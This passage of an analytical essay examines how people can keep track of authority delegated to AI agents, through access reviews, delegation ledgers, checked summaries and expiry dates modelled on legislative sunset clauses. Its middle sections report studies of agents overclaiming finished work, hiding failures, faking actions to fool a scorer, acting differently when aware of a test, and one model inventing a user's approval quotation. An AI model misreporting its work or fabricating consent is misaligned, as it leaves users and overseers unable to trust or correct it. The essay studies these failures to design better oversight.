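Baumer and colleagues ran a trial with 102 university participants to see what might help. Each participant reviewed 160 rights in an invented marketing department, using a document from which they could work out which 80 were excessive. One group started with no answers filled in, one with "keep" preselected for every right, and one with "remove" preselected.

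| Preselected answer | Average time | Rights removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 91.9% |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 92.3% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 89.4% |

The accuracy score averages how well people kept legitimate access and how well they withheld the rest. It started at 87.2%, so reviewing helped. But the reported error rates imply that the group with no preselected answers left about 19 of the 80 excessive rights in place and removed about eight legitimate ones. They made these errors even though they had all the information they needed and didn't have to worry about annoying colleagues.

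Preselecting "remove" led people to remove more. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance, though with 34 people in each group the trial could have missed a moderate effect. A better screen may mainly save time. In a study with 430 participants, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* (2014) found that a redesigned screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks but more accurate in only one.

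Baumer and colleagues also suggest grouping rights so that reviewers can make one meaningful decision about each group. They didn't test this, but for accumulated authority it may matter more than any default. If a review showed Ana her eight grants one at a time, it would repeat the procedure that produced the total. With the combined entry, she decides instead whether she wants an agent that can run small jobs alone.

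Organizations make this harder by dividing the review among many people. Baumer and colleagues note that a large company may spread hundreds of thousands of rights across hundreds of reviewers. In the company whose accounts office closed, each of the seven managers could review their own department's agent and find nothing wrong, because no manager's list would include the loss of the office.

It is also hard to tell whether a review has worked. ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* recommends tracking the share of rights that reviewers remove, and suggests considering less frequent reviews if they lead to few changes. That makes sense if the permissions are in good order, but a company whose reviewers approve everything without looking would also see a low figure, and it would be wrong to review less often.

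Speed and self-ratings are better signs of inattention. In Baumer's trial, the six people who finished within six minutes averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 91% overall. People's ratings of their own performance also matched their accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.61), so it may be worth asking them how they did. To find poor review decisions afterwards, Groll and three colleagues adapted a method from crowd labelling, in which many volunteers sort data such as images of galaxies.

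Ana has some advantages over a department head. She has eight grants to check instead of hundreds, she knows the business, and she bears the consequences of a bad decision herself. But she shares the reviewer's main difficulty. Withdrawing a grant gives her more work the next morning, while she may notice nothing for months if she wrongly keeps one.

### What a ledger misses and exposes

A ledger doesn't show authority an agent gains without being granted it. If Ana came to rely on the agent's advice or stopped reading the quotes she approves, the agent would gain real authority, but the ledger wouldn't change.

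A numbered log would catch some of the rest. The email draft that Claude created under "Needs approval" would appear as an action without a matching grant. Without such a log, Michael and Roesner confirmed that the draft needed no approval by looking in the browser's technical console, where few users would look. Ana could add informal handovers to the ledger at each review, but she would first have to notice them, and habits are easy to miss as they form. For advice and unread approvals, she would learn more from the measures of real authority than from any list of permissions.

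The ledger would also be worth stealing, because a fraudster who read Ana's would learn which bills her agent pays without asking. Surapani and colleagues call a complete log of agents' actions a high-value target, and suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who may read it and for what purpose, and limiting how long anyone keeps it. A ledger can contain much less than a log, because it needs the limit on a payment but not the client's emails. Bucci and colleagues add that if every delegation has an expiry date, a system can delete its record of a revoked one after that date.

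If the company behind Ana's agent keeps the ledger, it learns which of its competitors she uses and for what. If she keeps it herself, she depends on every company to send her accurate entries. Whoever keeps it, the agent shouldn't be able to edit it, because a compromised agent could then erase the evidence.

### When an unread record looks like consent

The most serious objection is that a ledger could make Ana's position worse. Suppose the combined entry sits on a settings page that she never opens. After an expensive mistake, the company could argue that it had told her what grants 4, 6, 7 and 8 allowed together and that she had left them in place. Companies have a reason to keep such records, because the GDPR requires an organization that relies on consent to be able to show that the person consented.

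Pandit and colleagues stress that a consent record can't by itself establish that the consent was valid, since validity also depends on things like how the company presented its request. According to Surapani and colleagues, a digital signature can show that the holder of a key delegated some authority, but not that she understood and intended what the agent later did with it. Ana's eight clicks have the same weakness, and would still have it if each one were cryptographically signed.

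A ledger can guard against this misuse by recording when Ana opened each entry and what she decided. If the company can see that she has never opened the combined entry, it has evidence that she may not know about the combination, which on Dougherty's view of consent makes it harder to justify not asking her. (Ana may prefer to read a summary of the ledger, which helps only if the summary is accurate.) Even opening the entry shouldn't count as agreement, just as Germany's constitutional court refused to treat parliament's silence as approval. The last field of the combined entry should change only after somebody has asked Ana and she has answered.

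## Whether AI-written summaries of handed-over decisions can be trusted

Ana can quickly read a ledger of eight grants, but the log of what her agent does with them is much longer. At 64 decisions a week, it grows by about 277 entries a month, which would take her more than two hours to read at 30 seconds each. A company with 50 such agents would have nearly 14,000 entries a month. Most people will want a summary, and an AI is the obvious choice to write it, because having a person read every entry would use up much of the time the agent saves. The agent that made the decisions can summarize them in a page within seconds, but Ana would then depend on the agent's own account of how it uses her authority.

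### Four ways a summary can mislead

Suppose that in November the agent hired three translators Ana has never heard of, turned away a $4,000 contract, agreed to pay $900 for the translation of a $450 job, and ran nine other small jobs from start to finish. Her monthly summary could mislead her about each of these in a different way:

| Fault | What the agent did | What Ana reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
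| False statement | Chose three new translators by itself | "You approved three new translators." |
| Omission | Turned away a $4,000 contract | Nothing |
| Misleading emphasis | Agreed to a $900 fee on a $450 job | Four paragraphs about meetings, then the fee in a list of 31 costs |
| Wording that makes a broad power sound routine | Quoted, accepted, staffed and paid for nine jobs | "Small-job admin is up to date." |

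Checking each sentence against the log would catch only the first fault, because the other three can occur in a summary with no false sentences. The fourth matters most for consent, because Ana could read about the small-job chain every month and still not realize that she has allowed it.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a summary can be trusted, because it gives every decision equal weight. If an agent makes 200 decisions in a month and four are high-stakes, a summary that covers only the other 196 has 98% coverage but omits the decisions the user most needs to know about. If a bad high-stakes decision would cost the user $3,000 and a bad ordinary one $20, that summary covers only about 25% of the money at stake.

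The omissions in a summary probably aren't random. A summary saves space by grouping similar decisions, so it can easily drop an unusual one that doesn't fit a group. If the summary left out four decisions at random, the chance of losing at least one of the four high-stakes ones would be about 8%, and the chance of losing all four would be about one in 65 million.

### How faithfully AI summarizes documents

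*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers that limited a finding, moved the finding from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Asking the model to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80.

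The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries of the same articles by experts who summarize research for a living. But the models varied a lot, and Claude's summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals. A change of tense also won't mislead many readers, and all ten models are now old.

Leaving out numbers is more serious for Ana. "The agent pays your small bills" fairly describes grant 4, but it could appear in a summary in place of "the agent paid 22 bills, four of them to companies you had never used".

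*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, looked at answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. The assistants seemed to be improving. ASIS International reports that 37% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

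These assistants had to find their own sources. An agent that summarizes a log already has its source, so its summaries should be more accurate, but they can still leave things out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on longer tasks. The researchers asked agents to review a set of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and hid one to four important defects in each set. Even when an agent had seen every line it needed to identify a defect, its final response left the defect out about 17% of the time. The agents may not have recognized some of these defects, but either way, someone reading only the response would not learn about them.

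Different models can describe the same flaw differently. Anthropic gave its models data-analysis code with planted flaws and found that Claude Mythos 5 noticed them as reliably as the earlier Opus 4.8. In one case, the code recorded two people's unknown ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user, but Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention". Mythos 5 did add that they skewed the results, so an attentive reader would have learned of the problem, though a hurried one might have thought the zeros were a deliberate choice.

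### Whether agents describe their own actions accurately

An agent's report on its own work is a harder case, because the agent may have failed to do what it was asked. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can compare the report with a full record of the agent's actions.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, did this for reports from real conversations between developers and agents. Anthropic has run its own tests, which it publishes in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers training, while the card for Mythos 5 describes a test in which the model came across leaked answers. The results range from less than 1% to 80%:

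| Source | Test conditions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smyth and colleagues | File reviews by 12 models, counting only those in which the agent left at least one file unopened | 80.4% claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real programming work | 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim |
| Anthropic, on Mythos 5 | Tasks in which the model saw leaked information after an instruction to report any leaks | About 25% failed to report it |
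| Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1 | Training tasks, counting only clear contradictions between the report and the actions | 0.18% |

The differences mostly reflect what each test counted. Anthropic's 0.18% comes from a classifier that ignores doubtful cases, so it would miss many of the claims that Yang and colleagues counted. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% leaves out the 32% of reviews in which agents opened every file. Across all reviews, 55% were misleading.

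The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying their rates to all agents. But they were lenient about what counted as opening a file, since one distinctive line was enough.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew to look further.

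In Yang and colleagues' study, the faults were often subtle. One agent reported that a new version of a website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the previous version. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

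*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts failures that users reported, found that 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating its own actions. This is a share of reported failures, not of all tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents misstate their actions.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.18%, Ana would get about one clearly false report every two months if her agent reported separately on each of its 277 monthly decisions. Nobody knows whether that rate would apply to her agent, since quoting prices is very different from a training task.

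Anthropic gave models records of failed programming work and asked them to summarize it. According to Digital Applied (2026), 4.6% of the summaries hid the failures, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic chose records in which an earlier model had misled the user, which made the test harder than ordinary work in that respect. However, the records were shorter than those of similar failures in real use.

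Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of test records for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, so low rates of misbehaviour in tests are weaker evidence about real use than they seem.

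Anthropic's monitoring found two rare incidents in which Fable 5.1 made up a user's words. In one, it needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it supplied a quotation the user had never written. In the other, it was supposed to count alerts that no human had answered, but it reset the count after claiming that a user, whose name it had invented, had told it "well done Claude!" An agent that could write to Ana's delegation ledger could similarly make up her answer about the small-job chain.

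### When the agent or its maker writes the report

Training can bias an AI agent's reports on its own work in the agent's favor. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because the people or models doing the grading can't always tell whether the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3 and began rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. An agent can produce misleading reports without wanting to keep its authority. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false reports of completion, treats false reports as a mismatch between the report and the record, not as evidence of intentional deception.

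The company has a more obvious motive. If Ana reads that her agent ran nine jobs for clients she has never met, she may withdraw grant 8 or cancel her subscription. The company also chooses the summarizer's instructions, and it can ask for a flattering summary without asking for anything false. Companies already make similar choices when they publish test results. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI presented scores for its GPT-6 Astra model as "the maximum at any effort", which is accurate but gives users little information about how the model performs at the setting they use.

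Outside evaluators reduce this conflict but don't remove it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement at the top of its page.

A company's reports about its own product can still be useful, especially when they are unflattering. Anthropic had little reason to invent the false approval or exaggerate the 25% failure rate, but its reassuring figures need more outside checking.

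### Comparing the remedies

The simplest change is to have a second model, preferably from another company, write the summary from the log. It would not be summarizing its own work, but it could still omit or play down the same things, or accept what the first agent wrote as true. Yang and colleagues describe a simulator that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate.

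A second model seems to check summaries better when it has specific instructions. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in reports, and it caught 60% of them. When they told it which kinds of fault to look for and had it compare each claim with the record, it caught 87%, with fewer false alarms. If a summary contained three such claims and the checker caught each one independently, it would find all three about two-thirds of the time with the specific instructions and about a fifth of the time without them. But a checker that starts from the claims in a summary won't find a decision that the summary omits, so someone has to tell it to start from the log as well.

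Fixed templates deal with omissions more directly. Ordinary software could fill in the same lines every month:

- New clients turned away: 1 (offer of $4,000)
- New translators hired without asking Ana: 3
- Fees higher than the price of the job: 1 ($900 for a $450 job)
- Other jobs run from quote to payment without Ana: 9

No model writes the lines in a template-based summary, so no model can soften the wording or hide an expensive mistake among descriptions of meetings. But a template includes only what its designer thought of. If the agent promised a client in an email that Ana would never work for a competitor, the software might record only "email sent". A model would have to read the email to recognize that the promise mattered.

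Links from each summary line to the log entries behind it let Ana check a surprising statement in seconds. They don't help her find omissions, because an omitted action has no line to link from. The software could fix this by checking that every log entry belongs to a summary line and listing any that don't. A line such as "other routine actions (46)" could still cover almost any action, so each high-stakes entry should get its own line.

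Random human checks can catch what the other methods don't, but they often miss rare decisions. If Ana read ten of the 200 log entries at random, she would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the four high-stakes decisions. With 50 entries, the chance would be only 69%. She should therefore also read the entries with the highest weights.

I would start with the template, because it takes little effort and the agent can't influence its wording. A second model could then look for unusual decisions the template doesn't cover and provide links so Ana can check them. Asking directly also seems to help. In Anthropic's test with leaked information, models that had seen the information acknowledged this in the vast majority of cases when asked.

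All of these remedies depend on a log that the agent can't alter, because even an accurate summary of a false log would mislead Ana. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which AI agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked actions.

### A test with planted grants

Researchers could test summaries by planting a few high-stakes grants in an invented ledger, where no agent can use them. The ledger might contain 40 grants, of which 36 are ordinary and four are not:

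- sign contracts of any size
- raise its own spending limit
- send client documents to anyone
- turn away new clients without telling the user

An AI would summarize the ledger without knowing which four grants of authority the researchers had planted. The researchers would count how many of the four it reported, then let readers see the summary for as long as people normally spend reading one. They would then ask the readers practical questions, such as "Could this agent sign a $5,000 contract without asking you?" This would catch soothing wording as well as omissions, because a reader who has seen "handles client paperwork" may answer no even when the agent has that power. Some ledgers should contain no planted grants, to show how often readers imagine powers that the agent doesn't have.

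The two results multiply. With invented figures, a comparison might come out like this:

| What people read | Planted grants included | Share of those that readers noticed | Share that reached readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own summary | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| A fixed template | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| The whole ledger | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In this example, the full ledger is the most complete document, but readers learn the least from it because approval fatigue also makes them read less carefully. A test that measured only what each summary included would score the ledger and the template equally.

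Smyth and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test, without human readers. They planted defects in files, rather than grants in a ledger, and measured which ones agents reported. They also checked that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. A test with planted grants should do the same, so that a missed grant can be attributed to the summary rather than to an unclear ledger. Ting Yan's experiment on overreaching agents involved people, but it measured which actions they blocked, not what they learned from a summary. Neither study shows how many high-stakes grants would be missed by both the AI that writes a summary and the person who reads it.

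## Whether expiry dates keep consent current

Even an accurate summary has no effect unless Ana reads it and acts on it. But with an expiring grant, the agent loses authority if she does nothing.

### Five forms of expiry

| What ends the grant | Example | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A date | Grant 8 ends on February 18, 90 days after Ana made it | Work that finishes sooner or runs later |
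| The end of a task | The agent may hire someone for one birth certificate, until the client has the translation | Grants with no single task, like all of Ana's |
| A number of uses | The agent may pay five bills | A single use that does great damage |
| Disuse | Access to a client's folder ends after 90 days untouched | Anything the agent does often |
| A change in the AI or its context | Grant 3 ends when the agent moves to a different model | Changes that nobody records |

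Software usually puts expiry dates on the tokens that let an agent use a service. According to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), one agent framework, CORAL, uses tokens that last 24 hours by default. Even a token that lasts only hours can let someone repeat an action the user wanted only once, such as a hotel booking.

A one-use limit would stop the second booking if the user had only one agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that with several agents, separate limits add up as separate budgets do.

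Android automatically resets permissions after a period of disuse. Ana's agent uses all eight of her grants every week, so the reset would leave them all in place.

If a grant expires when the agent changes, there must be a rule for which changes count, since asking Ana after every software update would be too burdensome. Zhang and Zhang suggest asking whether the changed part could influence an action that the grant controls. By that test, a saved memory can matter as much as a new model. Suppose the agent reads an email claiming that a certain firm's invoices need no checking, and stores this as a rule. Grant 4 is now more dangerous, even though the agent's model and tools haven't changed.

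*Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording what agents agree to when they use a service, requires fresh consent when the service has a new policy, the agent's capabilities change, or the person the agent acts for changes.

### When a token outlives its purpose

A token can stay valid long after the reason for granting it has gone. Surapani and colleagues point out that this authorization decay can happen within a single task, so an action that is acceptable as the first step may be unacceptable as the fiftieth. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between sessions, describes the failure as "a token outlives the consent that justified it". The survey found almost no work on retiring tokens when their authority lapses.

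*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested PORTICO, a system that controls which tools and files a coding agent can use. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file, asks for a second when needed, and loses access to the second once the program's tests pass.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same access at the same moments but never took it back. The two were equally successful at the tasks. Afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse the old access, while the other system allowed all ten. In a separate check, six forbidden file changes went through when access was not withdrawn, and none did when it was.

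These small, controlled tests suggest that withdrawing old access need not make an agent less useful, but they don't show how often agents would try to reuse it. The method needs a reliable sign that the task is over, and the agent's own report isn't enough. For code, that sign can be passing tests. For one of Ana's small jobs, it might be the client's confirmation that the translation has arrived.

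Authority can also become outdated before a task ends. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue. The approval includes the version number of the agent's limits at the time, 41. New evidence then leads the system to cut those limits, and the version number becomes 42. Software that checks only whether the order has approval would still send it, but Shajari's system refuses because the approval belongs to version 41. Similarly, if Ana cut the limit in grant 6 from $500 to $200 on Tuesday, a $450 quote that the agent queued on Monday shouldn't go out on Wednesday.

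Shajari calls this continuous authorization, and has tested it only in simulated trading. As in Zhang and Zhang's model, authority can grow or shrink below a ceiling. This keeps the agent's authority in line with the evidence that it is safe, but not necessarily with what Ana wants. The agent could pass every check for years after she stopped wanting it to hire people.

Ending a grant also takes more than deleting one token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that scheduled jobs, queued work and credentials derived from the original may all survive the deletion. If grant 8 expired at midnight, a subcontractor's agent might still have a working credential for Ana's files the next morning.

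### When a token lapses too soon

The opposite failure is a token that expires halfway through a job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that sets up a new employee by ordering hardware, creating an account and enrolling the person in benefits. This can take weeks, so a short-lived token tied to one login session would expire too soon. If the agent's access ended after the second step, the employee could be left without benefits.

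Suppose Ana's grant 4 expires on a Friday night, a few hours after a subcontractor delivers a translation. The agent has accepted the job and hired the subcontractor but can no longer pay the subcontractor.

Longer terms avoid this but give an attacker who takes over the agent more time to use its access. But Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent renewals tire people and push them towards broad "remember my approval" settings, which would bring back the standing permissions.

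### How sunset clauses are supposed to work

Legislators used expiry dates long before software companies did. A sunset clause ends a law or a public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause is meant to require action from people who want to keep a power, rather than from people who want to end it.

As a simple model, suppose the House, the Senate and the president each decide by coin toss whether to support a surveillance power, and that repealing or renewing it takes all three. An ordinary law then survives seven times out of eight, because it stays in force unless it is repealed, while a law with a sunset clause survives one time in eight, because it ends unless it is renewed.

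The Mercatus Center, a policy research centre, adds that a legislature can use sunset reviews to bargain with the executive, because the reviews make its threat to end an agency credible.

Ana decides alone, without a Senate that must also agree. If she decides by coin toss, a grant survives half the time whether or not it has an expiry date. For one person, an expiry date helps only by making her consider a question she would otherwise have ignored, so it depends much more on attention than a sunset clause does.

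### What happened to the surveillance powers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance. Congress put expiry dates on three of the most disputed powers. The first, Section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. The second allowed wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone. The third, which came from a later law, allowed surveillance of suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a group.

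Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists these expiry dates:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2005 | Extended the powers to February 3, 2006 |
| February 3, 2006 | Extended them, eventually to the end of 2009 |
| December 31, 2009 | Extended them to February 28, 2010, in a defence spending act |
| February 28, 2010 | Extended them for a year |
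| February 28, 2011 | Extended them to May 27, 2011 |
| May 27, 2011 | Extended them to June 1, 2015 |
| June 1, 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then extended them to December 15, 2019 |
| December 15, 2019 | Extended them to March 15, 2020 |
| March 15, 2020 | Let them lapse |

Only one of the nine expiry dates ended the powers for more than a day. Four of the eight extensions lasted about three months or less, which suggests that Congress was often postponing a decision rather than reviewing the powers.

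Still, some renewals changed the terms. One required the government to give facts showing that the records it wanted were relevant, and required a senior FBI officer to approve demands for library records. The 2015 renewal added limits, two years after the press revealed that the government was collecting telephone records in bulk. The expiry date gave Congress an occasion to act, but new information about how the government had used the power probably mattered more. A renewal screen for grant 8 should therefore show Ana whom the agent has hired since the last renewal.

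According to EFF, a digital rights group, the House passed a bill extending Section 215 for three years with modest reforms, but the two chambers never agreed on a final version. The lapse in 2020 therefore doesn't show that Congress had decided the powers were unnecessary. The lapse was also only partial, because the law let the government keep using the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

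### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from communications companies. It was due to expire in April 2026 but was extended to June. A last-minute attempt to extend it again then failed, according to ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. The authority had never lapsed before, according to DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026).

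The legal authority for a key U.S. surveillance program lapsed in June, but the surveillance didn't have to stop. A court authorizes the collection each year, and the law lets it continue until that authorization runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

In November, supporters were trying to restore the power before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* a plan to put the extension in the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the programme. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that privacy advocates accused Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner of ignoring the voters.

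Sunset clauses sometimes end powers, including one that the government says contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefings. But the reason may have little to do with the power itself. Similarly, if Ana's grants lapsed while she was on holiday, that wouldn't show she had stopped wanting them.

The way these laws treat unfinished work would suit AI agents. When a grant expires, the agent could finish and pay for jobs it had already accepted but take no new ones. This would prevent most of the harm from authority lapsing mid-task. This extra time would need its own end date, since some jobs, like some investigations, can go on for years.

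### What scholars make of the record

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that sunset clauses in security laws do more harm than good. They rarely lead Congress to reconsider a law seriously, partly because presidents have so much influence over counterterrorism. They also make the law easier to pass, because doubtful legislators can tell themselves it is temporary. Ana could similarly accept grant 8, which she might otherwise have refused, because it lasts only 90 days, and then renew it out of habit.

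Renewal debates in Britain give some support to this view. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes a 2003 House of Lords debate on renewing a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. Four members spoke, including the minister who proposed the renewal. In 2006, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing another counterterrorism law. Parliamentary procedure often limits such debates to an hour and a half. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) expected, based on past experience, that a sunset clause on the Australian security service's questioning and detention powers would make little difference.

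Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, disagrees, and compares Section 702 with the 2001 and 2002 authorizations of military force, which had no expiry dates. Lauenroth thinks repeated renewals made Congress deliberate about Section 702, and that an expiry date would almost certainly have produced a narrower 2001 law. The second claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what Congress would have done. But Berman's argument has a similar gap, since some of the laws with sunset clauses might have passed without them and been permanent from the start.

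Evidence also comes from American states, many of which use sunset laws for agencies and regulations. Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study covering 1963 to 2022 that separates three kinds of sunset law. Quandt, who co-wrote the study, reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunsets on agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied widely between states. Sunsets worked best when legislators believed the threat of expiry and had to actively choose renewal. The study is about government efficiency, so it is only indirect evidence about consent, but the two conditions also apply to Ana. If losing grant 3 would leave 12 emails a week unanswered, she will renew it whatever she thinks of it. Expiry is a more believable threat if the agent goes back to drafting replies for her approval instead of stopping.

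### How many renewals a year

Renewals take time even when they change nothing. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* counts at least seven House votes in 2011 on extending the PATRIOT Act powers, and adds that intelligence agencies have to prepare for a shutdown each time a deadline approaches.

If each of Ana's eight grants lasts 90 days, she has to renew each one about four times a year:

8 × 365 ÷ 90 ≈ 32 renewals a year

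That is about one renewal every 11 days, which is manageable. But a company with 15 agents like hers has 120 grants and about 487 renewals a year, or 1.3 a day. Tomašev and colleagues ask the related question of how many agents one person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, and note that the answer depends on the work.

Longer terms for low-stakes grants help. By the weights used earlier to measure Ana's total, choosing which emails she sees, accepting jobs and choosing subcontractors account for 81% of what she has at stake. She could keep those three grants on 90-day terms and give the other five a year each. A single review of all the grants every 90 days reduces the number of interruptions further:

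| Arrangement | Ana, 8 grants | Company, 120 grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every grant on a 90-day term | 32 a year | 487 a year |
| Three in eight on 90 days, the rest on a year | 17 a year | 258 a year |
| One review of all grants every 90 days | 4 a year | 4 a year |

The joint reviews in the last row save time only if the reviewer can consider similar grants together. At 30 seconds a grant, the company's 487 separate renewals take about four hours a year. Four joint reviews of 120 grants take an hour each, so the total is about the same.

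A system can also make fewer requests by asking only when something changes. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that reuses a person's earlier consent for actions within a boundary she has already accepted, and asks again when an action would cross it. In a study with 16 people, the system let 41.9% of the agents' actions go ahead without a new request. But Ana's agent could run small jobs for years within its existing boundaries, so someone would still need to ask her about them on a set date.

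These arrangements matter little if people nearly always say yes. In the company whose reviewers removed 1.2% of access rights, a right would survive about 83 reviews on average, or more than 20 years with 90-day terms. Expiry should do better than these reviews because a forgotten grant ends by default, but one-click renewal removes much of that advantage.

### Renewing grants singly or together

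If Ana's grants expire on different dates, renewing them has the same flaw as reviewing them one at a time. She could consider every request carefully for years and never be asked about the small-job chain. The renewals would also add 32 approvals a year to the record, making her consent to the total look stronger than it is.

A joint review shows her the total, but it can become a choice between keeping everything and losing everything. If refusing means that nobody answers her email tomorrow, she will probably accept the whole package, including grant 8. Congress has the same problem when an extension is put into a defence bill, which makes it hard to vote against. A dispute over one power can also block the renewal of others that few people object to. Liu reports that the dispute over Section 215 complicated the renewal of all three PATRIOT Act powers in 2015.

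The solution is to ask about the grants together but let Ana answer in parts. The review would start with the 64 decisions, the small-job chain and what the agent had done since the last review. It would have no button for renewing everything. Ana would answer separately about running whole jobs, a power she had never been asked about. If she didn't answer, the agent would have to show her each new client before accepting a job. Her low-stakes grants could continue until the next review, so the power to run whole jobs would lapse first, and she could let it go without losing help with her calendar.

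Ana might still click yes without thinking, and no screen can prevent that. Whether one hasty yes to the total counts for more than 32 careful ones to the parts depends on what determines the scope of consent. Dougherty holds that the evidence available to others determines it. On that view, a clear answer to a clear question counts for a lot, though less if the software can detect that she spent two seconds on it. If her intention determines the scope instead, a click she gave no thought to adds very little.

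Unlike Ana, a company can add a second voter. It could let the manager whose department benefits from an agent propose renewing the agent's grants, but require agreement from someone who would have to deal with its mistakes, such as the head of accounts. Without that agreement, the grants would lapse. This would restore some of the shift in burden that makes sunset clauses work, and the head of accounts would see all the departments' grants at once.
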